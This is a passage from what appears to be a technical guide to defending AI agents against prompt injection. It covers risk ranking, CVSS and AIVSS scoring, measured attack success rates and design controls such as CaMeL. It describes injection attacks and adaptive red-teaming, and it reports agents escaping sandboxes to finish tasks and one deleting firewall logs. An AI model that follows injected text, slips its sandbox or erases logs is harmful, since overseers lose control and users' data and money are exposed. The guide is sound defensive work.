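| Only 2 messages seek records | $40,000 | $2,000 | Theft, by 20 times |
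| 800 messages seek refunds | $400,000 | $20,000 | Theft, by 20 times |
| Only 2 messages seek records and a theft costs $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | Theft, by 2 times |
| The same, and 800 messages seek refunds | $4,000 | $20,000 | Refunds, by 5 times |

The losses differ by a factor of 200, so no single tenfold error changes the order. Two tenfold errors in the same direction combine to a factor of 100, which shrinks the gap to a factor of two. Three combine to a factor of 1,000, which puts refunds first.

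The team can also calculate how much a theft would have to cost for the two paths to tie. With one successful theft a year, that amount is $2,000. People who disagree about whether a theft costs $400,000 or $150,000 will probably agree that it costs more than $2,000, which is enough to rank the two paths.

The size of the expected losses is much less certain than the ranking of the attack paths. If the estimated success rate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected loss from theft could be as low as $40,000 or as high as $4,000,000, but the ranking stays the same. This uncertainty matters when the team compares the loss with the price of a control.

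If the two paths had expected losses of $40,000 and $25,000, one modest error would reverse their ranking. It is then better to treat them as tied and choose between them by reversibility, or to spend the next week of testing on whichever guess affects the result most.

### What CVSS measures

Many security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and may prefer it to estimates in dollars. FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns and manages CVSS. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for almost all known software vulnerabilities.

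To produce a base score, an assessor chooses a value for each of a set of metrics. Some describe whether the attack works over the internet, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Six others, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out, describe the impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems that the attack reaches afterwards. Each of these six is rated high, low or none. A published equation turns the choices into a number from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

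FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The score describes the worst case for a flaw wherever it occurs. A company can adjust it with threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which reflect the company's own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using both.

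Even with those adjustments, CVSS suits agents poorly. It is designed for product flaws that a vendor can patch and that are much the same wherever the product runs. All agents built on the same language model share its weakness to injection, but the harm depends on which tools each team has connected. An assessor can allow for this by scoring the agent and its tools as one system, but the scoring options are still coarse. Attack complexity is either low or high, so the assessor cannot record that, say, 5% of attempts succeed. A false refund of $500 and a false payment of $5 million both damage integrity, and the assessor has only two levels to distinguish them.

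CVSS barely covers reversibility. Version 4.0 has a metric called Recovery, but it is supplemental, and under FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, supplemental metrics do not change the final score.

### What AIVSS adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Its formula has two steps:

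AARS = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount that the agent's capabilities add to the base score. They can add at most the difference between the base score and 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that difference is added. To get the factor sum, the assessor scores each of ten characteristics 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The right-hand column below shows example scores for the support assistant.

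| Factor | What earns a full 1.0 | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's agreement | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Uses broad signals from its surroundings to make decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very differently on identical inputs, with weak safeguards | 1.0 |
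| Opacity | Leaves little trace of why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with many other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its own tools or write and run code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **5.0** |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because injections are written in ordinary language and take little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has validated. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

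Suppose an assessor gives record theft a CVSS base score of 8.7 and the false refund 6.9. For record theft, the agent's capabilities add 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63, which makes an AIVSS score of 9.3, or Critical. For the refund, they add 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.50, which makes 8.4, or High. The scores rank the two paths in the same order as their expected losses, but the 0.9 difference doesn't show that one loss is 200 times the other. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. It tells teams not to average them and to treat scores in the same band as equivalent.

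That last instruction does little to help a team rank its findings, because the AIVSS formula puts most of them in the top bands. OWASP scores ten example risks. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four bands, but their AIVSS scores fall into only two, with seven risks in Critical and three in High.

AIVSS is more useful for showing why a score is high. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1, so most of the total comes from the agent's characteristics. OWASP concludes that patching the underlying flaw would achieve little and the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory.

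### How much of a score is judgement

The arithmetic in these systems is exact, but people choose almost everything that goes into it. A CVSS assessor decides whether an impact is high or low, and the equation itself encodes expert opinion. In 2022, a draft evaluation of the version 3 equation by NIST, the US standards institute, tested how well the equation matched the views of the people who maintain CVSS. A good result on such a test shows that the equation reflects those experts' views, not that high-scoring flaws do more damage.

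AIVSS adds twelve more choices: the ten factors, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. OWASP's rubric narrows these choices, but OWASP's own examples do not always follow it. In the shifted-goal case, OWASP scores self-modification at 1.0 because the agent updates its own goal. The rubric reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that generate and run code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration. Using 0.5 lowers the overall score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the finding from High to Medium.

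The support assistant's scores are just as sensitive. A stricter assessor might give 1.0 for tools, context, opacity and persistence because the assistant can open any record and write to any address, and nobody can tell from its logs why it did so. That would raise the factor sum to 7.0 and the refund path's score to 9.0. Both paths would then be Critical, and a team that followed OWASP's instruction about bands would treat an expected loss of $2,000 the same as one of $400,000.

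The mitigation factor has the largest effect. Since no score can exceed 10, a finding with partial mitigation cannot score above 8.3, and one with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7. Accepting that some defences exist is therefore enough to keep any finding out of the Critical band. Yet even a control that blocked an attack path completely would leave two thirds of the score unless the assessor also revised the other inputs. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation a "provisional anchor" that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

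Expected losses also depend on guesses, but the company can correct those guesses with experience. It can count the refund fraud it discovers, test how often injected emails succeed against its assistant, and compare the real cost of a breach with the $400,000 it assumed. It could not use later events to check whether the assistant's opacity score should have been 0.5 or 1.0.

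## Controls that make an agent harder to fool

A team can lower the attack success rate without changing its agent's permissions. It can choose a model trained to give some sources of text priority over others, mark text that comes from outside, add a warning to the system prompt (the standing instructions that open the agent's prompt), or run a detector that looks for injected instructions. These controls are all probabilistic. For each one, a team needs to know how many attacks get through, how much legitimate work it obstructs, and how hard the attackers in the tests were trying.

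### Training a model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt, as the roles in Codex do, and usually puts tool output last. Developers train the model to follow this ranking by giving it prompts in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, classifies this training as a control within the model, separate from the controls a team can add around it.

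This training helps most when the conflict is obvious, such as when an email tells an assistant to drop its user's request and do something else. It probably helps less with a message like the restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced, which made the theft look like part of the user's task.

Red Hat reports that instruction-hierarchy training improved results by 10% to 63% over baseline, depending on the benchmark. The success rate was still only about 95% on the best test and as low as 72% on others, and Red Hat considers a 5% failure rate too high to rely on. A related method, Instructional Segment Embedding, improved results by 15% to 18% by teaching the model to distinguish system instructions, user instructions, data and output.

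A false alarm here means the agent refuses legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the steps come from the lowest-ranked source, and a model that applied the hierarchy too strictly would ignore them. Red Hat doesn't report how often this happens. The training adds no extra step when the agent runs, but a team that buys a finished model can't adjust the training. Red Hat objects because it wants an agent's designers, not the model's developer, to decide how much to trust each data source.

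### Marking untrusted text

Software can mark outside text before the model reads it, by putting delimiters around it or transforming it so that its origin stays visible throughout. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, together with hardened system prompts and a detector. Marking needs no retraining, unlike ASIDE, which changes how the model represents data internally. But delimiters are ordinary tokens, and a model may give them too little weight.

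Marking uses a few extra tokens. It blocks nothing, so it raises no alarms, but it could make a model less likely to act on marked text when the user wants it to.

Marking's limited coverage is a bigger problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, planted instructions in web pages, stored memory, PDFs and other inputs, and ran agents on five models. They tried marking tool results with delimiters, filtering text by keyword before an agent saved it to memory, and using a second model to classify outgoing queries. Each control failed on at least one input channel, and so did all three together, even though the attacks were fixed and undisguised. The memory filter, for instance, never examines instructions already in memory. Only 80 of the runs on text inputs combined an attack with a defence, which is too few to rank the controls or to estimate how much marking helps on the channels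 it covers.

The channel that carried the injection also mattered when there was no added defence. DeepSeek Chat followed none of the 24 injections it read from memory but all 8 that arrived in tool results. These samples are small, but their 95% confidence intervals (roughly 0–14% and 68–100%) are far apart. A team that tested only the memory channel would have missed the failures in tool results.

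### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest control to add is a paragraph in the system prompt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the paragraph that the AI company Reflection uses. It tells the model to treat tool outputs as data. The model may use a value from a tool output, such as a file path, in the next step of the user's task, but it must not take instructions from the output about what to do next.

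Reflection tested this warning on 11 models with two sets of simulated tasks adapted from the benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Every attack used the same message template, written to look like it came from the user, and Reflection did not tailor it to any model or to the warning. The table covers five of the models and includes the percentage-point change in the share of ordinary tasks each model completed when not under attack.

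| Model | AgentDojo tasks: attack success without and with the warning | AgentDojo tasks: change in completed tasks | AgentDyn tasks: attack success without and with the warning | AgentDyn tasks: change in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 0.0 | 45.4% → 4.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | −1.1 | 38.6% → 11.6% | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% → 0.5% | +2.0 | 10.0% → 0.7% | −5.0 |
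| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | −5.2 | 17.0% → 0.5% | +1.7 |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | −1.0 | 3.6% → 0.0% | +1.7 |

The warning has a small and inconsistent effect on how many tasks agents complete. A drop of 5 percentage points on the AgentDyn tasks is 3 tasks out of 60, and some models did slightly better with the warning than without it.

A low attack success rate can also mislead if the agent does little work. Without the warning, 4.6% of the attacks on the AgentDyn tasks succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks. Reflection notes that part of its apparent resistance came from failing to act.

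*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found almost no benefit from a warning of this kind. It tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against attacks at six levels. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6% without the warning and 99.4% with it. This is compatible with the earlier result. A capable model can apply the warning to a familiar attack, but when a model follows injections about half the time, a modest improvement on each attempt makes almost no difference over ten attempts.

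Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reject prompts as a way to protect data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises their guidance. They say an agent told to show a user only permitted records will reveal others if someone persuades it to, so they want software to check the user's permissions before the records reach the model. Their objection is a good reason not to use a prompt as an access rule, but the warning in Reflection's test is still worth including because it stopped many simple attacks.

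### Detectors

A detector is a classifier, often a second language model, that examines text for signs of prompt injection. It can check the agent's inputs, such as an email or a tool's output, or the actions the agent is about to take. Anthropic uses both kinds of check in some products. Its "probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous.

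The system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's tests, gives results with and without these detectors. In coding tasks, Anthropic found that the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5 and from 7.03% to 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. For Claude Mythos 5, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%. In browser tasks, auto mode cut it from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5, across 129 test environments with ten attempts in each. Even with no failures in 129 environments, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% of such environments.

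Anthropic argues that because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, an attack must defeat both independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But the browser results show only the combined effect, so they can't establish that the errors are unrelated. Two classifiers with similar training might well miss the same attacks.

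Red Hat describes a trade-off between a filter's strength and its speed and cost. A filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a smaller model than the agent does, and the agent's larger model may follow an instruction that the filter fails to recognise. A filter as capable as the agent's own model makes every request slower and more expensive.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms, because most messages are harmless. Suppose the support assistant receives 50,000 genuine emails a year along with its 100 hostile ones, and a detector catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so about 85% of the alarms are false. If the company blocks everything the detector flags, 500 customers get no answer. If staff check each alarm, they will read about two a day and soon expect each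 one to be false. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 50 of 140 alarms would be false. Anthropic's injection results don't include a false-alarm rate, so a team has to measure it on its own mail.

### What AgentDojo's scores predicted

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became a standard test for these controls. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases. In each case, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data that contains an attack, which succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The baseline attacks are fixed, and each gets one attempt.

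The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined how far such scores can be trusted. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST released in January 2025, describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best performers on AgentDojo. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they had not been written for those settings.

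AgentDojo results had correctly indicated that this version of the model resisted known attacks better than its predecessor, but they did not predict what would happen once skilled people studied the model's particular weaknesses. The 81% rate comes from one old model and can't be used to estimate the rate for a current one, but any score from fixed attacks has the same limitation: it doesn't show how well a model will resist attacks tailored to it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks have since easily bypassed published defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate.

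AgentDojo's default attack now barely distinguishes between the stronger models. In Reflection's version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both scored 0.0% over 949 episodes, even without the warning. Reflection cautions that this does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the most serious attack path. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five malicious tasks, but the rate varied widely by task. Stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since the harm would be so great. A team should therefore estimate the success rate for each attack path instead of applying one benchmark average to all of them.

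### Attack success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page, saw the preceding conversation, and knew which harmful action to aim for. Attackers could revise their text after each reply. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

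These rates understate how vulnerable the models are to a skilled attacker, although Dziemian and colleagues regard them as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since real attackers know less about their target. The rates pool experts with beginners and count every trial message, including those that nobody submitted for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

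A model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, scores on that test correlated only weakly with resistance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using security comparisons to inform the choice of model.

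The table gives newer figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts. Shade is an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Attempts | Were the attacks adaptive? | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly: Shade trained on the same scenarios with earlier models | 0.56%; with probes 0.18% | 13; with probes 4 |
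| Computer use through a screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes: Shade trained directly on the test cases | 0.54%; with probes 0.25% | 1; with probes 1 |
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 environments | Anthropic calls the test adaptive; professional testers wrote the attacks | 3.70%; with auto mode 0% | 11; with auto mode 0 |

The card also compares developers' models, using 1,130 fixed attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition. The testers selected these attacks because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When attackers had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards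 and its competitors' models through public services that may have included some, which would have favoured the competitors.

A model's attack success rate in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in coding tasks and 29.7% succeeded in browser tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content.

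*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), an outside test of models that write compliance documents, found much higher rates. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average of the five models, at 10.7%, compared with 0.31% in Anthropic's coding test and 0.93% in its browser test. Sonnet 5 almost never followed instructions to disclose data or override its task, so other kinds of injection must account for most of that average. The outside result does not refute Anthropic's, because corrupting a document is a different outcome from taking a harmful action with a tool. A team whose agent writes documents would still do better to start from the higher figure.

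### From one attempt to five hundred

Most published rates describe a single attempt, but an attacker can usually send more than one email. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

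1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. That chance passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches 92% at 500.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

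If a control cuts p, the chance that a single message fools the agent, to a fifth of its previous value, the attacker must send about five times as many messages for the same chance of success. This helps substantially if each message takes money or effort or risks discovery, but only a little if a program writes and sends the messages.

The independence assumption fails when some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the formula predicts that a 0.54% success rate over 200 attempts per scenario would break about 9 of the 14 scenarios, but only one broke. All the successes, about 15 of 2,800 attempts, came in that scenario, so its rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, while the formula gives about 10% using the average rate. The coding test showed the same pattern more mildly, with 13 broken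 scenarios where the formula predicts 27. For a given average rate, this unevenness can only lower the share of scenarios that break, but the average then greatly understates the risk to an agent in a vulnerable one.

An older result fits this too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports prompt injection success rates of 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

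Resending the same prompt also brings diminishing returns. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ten different attempts on the small model had a 99.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 93.6% for one prompt sent ten times.

An attack that has worked once will often work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, although new attempts on those models seldom succeeded. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. An attacker who has found a working text therefore has a better than 0.5% chance of success with the next message, and may also have one against another company's agent.

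Defenders can learn too. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and a company that notices the tenth suspicious email may block the sender before the eleventh. The formula leaves out learning by attackers and defenders, so it only roughly estimates how risk grows with repetition, and the actual risk could be higher or lower.

### Bulk attacks and persistent attackers

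These controls are good value against attackers who send the same message to many targets and move on. If a better model and a warning cut the success rate of attacks on the support assistant from 5% to 0.5%, the expected yearly loss from 20 attempts on customer records would fall from $400,000 to $40,000. The Frontier Model Forum also supports using classifiers, because enforced controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. The assistant has to read strangers' emails, and a classifier can remove some of the hostile ones without blocking the rest.

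The $40,000 estimate holds only if attackers keep sending just 20 messages a year. Someone targeting this company's records could send 500. The formula then gives a 92% chance of at least one theft and an expected loss of roughly $370,000 from the first theft alone. Dziemian and colleagues similarly note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

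The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model's reasoning, such as restricting tools or separating reading from acting. A team that expects a persistent attacker should assume a success rate close to 100% when deciding what the assistant may do, and use the 0.5% rate only to estimate losses from bulk attacks.

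## Controls that limit what a fooled agent can do

Suppose an injection has succeeded and the attacker controls the support assistant, which can open any record, email anyone and pay refunds. The controls that still help at this point are mostly enforced controls. They limit the damage the assistant can do, although they don't prevent the injection, and they remain just as effective after hundreds of hostile messages. Most of them also remove something the agent could have used for legitimate work.

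### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Under least privilege, the software that receives an email would identify the customer and give the support assistant's lookup tool a credential for that customer's record alone. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests preventing a furniture shop's chatbot from reaching another user's data during a session. The customer's identity must come from a login or some other check outside the model, since anyone can sign an email with someone else's name. If the email tool is also limited to the address on file, a forged request would at worst send a customer their own record.

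Together, these two restrictions stop an attacker from using an email to steal a record. They don't prevent false refunds, and they block some honest requests. For example, a customer who asks about a present her husband ordered from his own account would have to wait for a member of staff.

OpenAI describes how a company can tie credentials to a task. When someone gives the agent work, the company's systems create a token that identifies the person and the running agent and sets out what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each intended for a specific resource and action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking permission at every request. In their procurement example, the organisation checked it only at launch.

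Short-lived credentials alone do little against prompt injection, because the attack takes effect during the task, while the credential is still valid. They mainly help when someone steals a credential to use later. A team worried about injection should limit what a credential can access before shortening how long it lasts.

A further step is to keep passwords away from the model. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes a separate process that adds the password after the agent has requested a tool by name, so the model never sees the password and can't reveal it. But if the agent still writes the web request, an attacker can get it to address the request to a hostile server, and the process will send the password there. McKerchar's stronger version fixes the address and format of the request and lets the agent choose only the tool and its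 parameters. The agent then can't improvise, and every integration needs its own definition, so he suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive ones. An attacker can still misuse a permitted call without learning the password.

### Allow lists for tools and destinations

An allow list names what an agent may use, and software blocks everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing both approved tools and their approved versions. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain the ability to write in its next update, and advises blocking any new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. A list of approved versions would have protected companies that had approved a harmless release of postmark-mcp from the later release that copied their data out.

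The list has to reflect everything a tool can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, a standard command for locating files, which can also execute code on the files it finds. They recommend replacing it with a tool that only searches. Tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. An agent restricted to finding and moving files could still find the confidential ones and move them to a public network drive.

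An outbound allow list limits which destinations an agent can contact. If the email assistant in OpenAI's example could contact only the company's own servers, an injected instruction to send out the tax file in a web address would fail. According to McKerchar, comprehensive outbound controls can take an agent out of the lethal trifecta entirely. The list must also cover email recipients. Data can still leak through an approved destination if outsiders can read what the agent posts there. For example, the GitHub connector that Willison described could publish private code without contacting any site but GitHub.

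Strict outbound lists hamper agents that do research, because the agents can't visit a site that nobody has approved. Each new integration also adds maintenance. McKerchar suggests some looser measures for such agents, including blocking newly registered domains, flagging large uploads, and tying each password to the services where it belongs so that software can block it anywhere else. These measures catch only some thefts. A filter that detects passwords, for example, would not detect a customer's medical history in a paragraph of ordinary prose.

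### Sandboxes

Sandboxes matter most for agents that write and run code, since an injection can make such an agent run a malicious program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions from company databases by writing Python programs. They judge that sandboxing those programs doesn't make the agent less useful, although a sandboxed program could still put confidential figures into the chart it was supposed to draw.

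McKerchar found that most agent products include some kind of sandbox but often leave it switched off. Claude Code's sandbox restricts file and network access through the operating system, and OpenClaw, another agent product, can run tool calls in separate containers. McKerchar also reports that agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they could not complete a task inside one. He prefers to use remote machines where possible rather than local sandboxes, which often share a kernel with everything else on the computer.

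A sandbox would hardly help the support assistant. The assistant runs no code, and an attacker who wanted a record or a refund would use the tools the assistant is supposed to have.

### Transaction limits

The $500 limit applies to each refund separately, so an attacker who found wording that always worked and sent it 500 times in a day could take $250,000. A daily limit of $1,000 on all automatic refunds combined would cap that day's loss at $1,000, whatever the attack success rate. The total loss would then depend on how quickly someone noticed, so a company that reviewed its refunds weekly could lose up to $7,000.

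A daily limit also affects honest customers, who must wait for staff once the assistant reaches it, and an attacker could use it up to disrupt the service. Limits tied to the order are less disruptive. The payment software could refuse any refund larger than the purchase and return money only to the card that paid for it. A fraudster would then have to buy something first and could gain no more than its price.

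OpenAI recommends enforcing a limit as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system itself should check the amount. The limit then holds whichever tool the agent uses to reach that system. But a payment can be within every limit and still be unauthorised, like the subscription renewal that OpenAI's invoice agent attempted. The company therefore also needs a rule about which kinds of payment the agent may make.

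### Logs and rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It can restore a deleted file or an altered record but can't recall a sent email, so it helps against sabotage and does almost nothing against theft. The company also has to notice the damage before it can undo it, which is one reason to keep logs.

OpenAI says a log should record at least who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. It advises redacting sensitive content, because a full record of every prompt would be a store of private data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that software hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Either rule would have stopped the agent in their earlier example from deleting the firewall logs when it installed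 a patch.

When a company finds an attack in its logs, it has to both stop the agent and revoke the agent's credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Existing security software can help detect attacks by spotting, say, an agent that launches an unfamiliar program. McKerchar notes that such software monitors what a command does but not why, so it would treat a destructive deletion as normal if the command looked ordinary.

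The agencies give no measurements of how much harm their recommended practices prevent. The argument for logs, allow lists and narrow credentials is based on how these controls work, and a team has to check that its own versions work as intended.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The controls so far restrict which actions an agent can take, but the model still selects from the permitted ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose restricting that selection too. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that apply the principle to different kinds of task.

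| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the menu | The agent can't handle requests that its designers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email | The agent can't change course because of what it reads |
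| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the model with tools handles the result as a sealed variable | Corrupt the value inside the variable | The model with tools can't react to the content |
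| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software runs on the outside data | Corrupt values that the program uses | The model must anticipate what the program will encounter |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's text from the prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query | The answer ignores any detail that the query left out |

In one example, an agent searches for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In an ordinary design, instructions in a hostile file could make the agent collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, one model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. The hostile file can still be mistaken for an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a real invoice.

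A small test supports the dual LLM pattern. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that injections disguising the theft of a secret succeeded 38.8% of the time when the only defence was giving the untrusted text its own role in the prompt, and 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a published defence. The dual LLM pattern stopped the leak by splitting the work between a planner that never read the page and a reader that could still follow the injection but never had access to the secret.

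Red Hat describes a related design called type-directed privilege separation. Agents without privileges read the dangerous text and convert it into data of approved types, with no free text, and privileged agents act on that data. In benchmarks, the design greatly reduced successful injections and eliminated some kinds of injection. But developers have to build it separately for each application, and agents sometimes did worse at their tasks because the conversion removed context they needed. An attacker can also waste the company's money by keeping the unprivileged agents busy.

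### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. CaMeL extends the dual LLM pattern by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Ordinary software checks these labels before any tool runs. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed this Google DeepMind work as a break from years of "alarmingly little progress".

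*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a three-line plan. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. An attacker has posted a message in the channel that gives a false address for Bob and tells the assistant to forward every private message to that address.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
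2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for an email address. The order to forward private messages has no effect, because the program contains no such step and this model can't add one. The false address does work, and the model returns it.
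4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable and labels it untrusted, because it came from untrusted messages. The privileged model never sees it.
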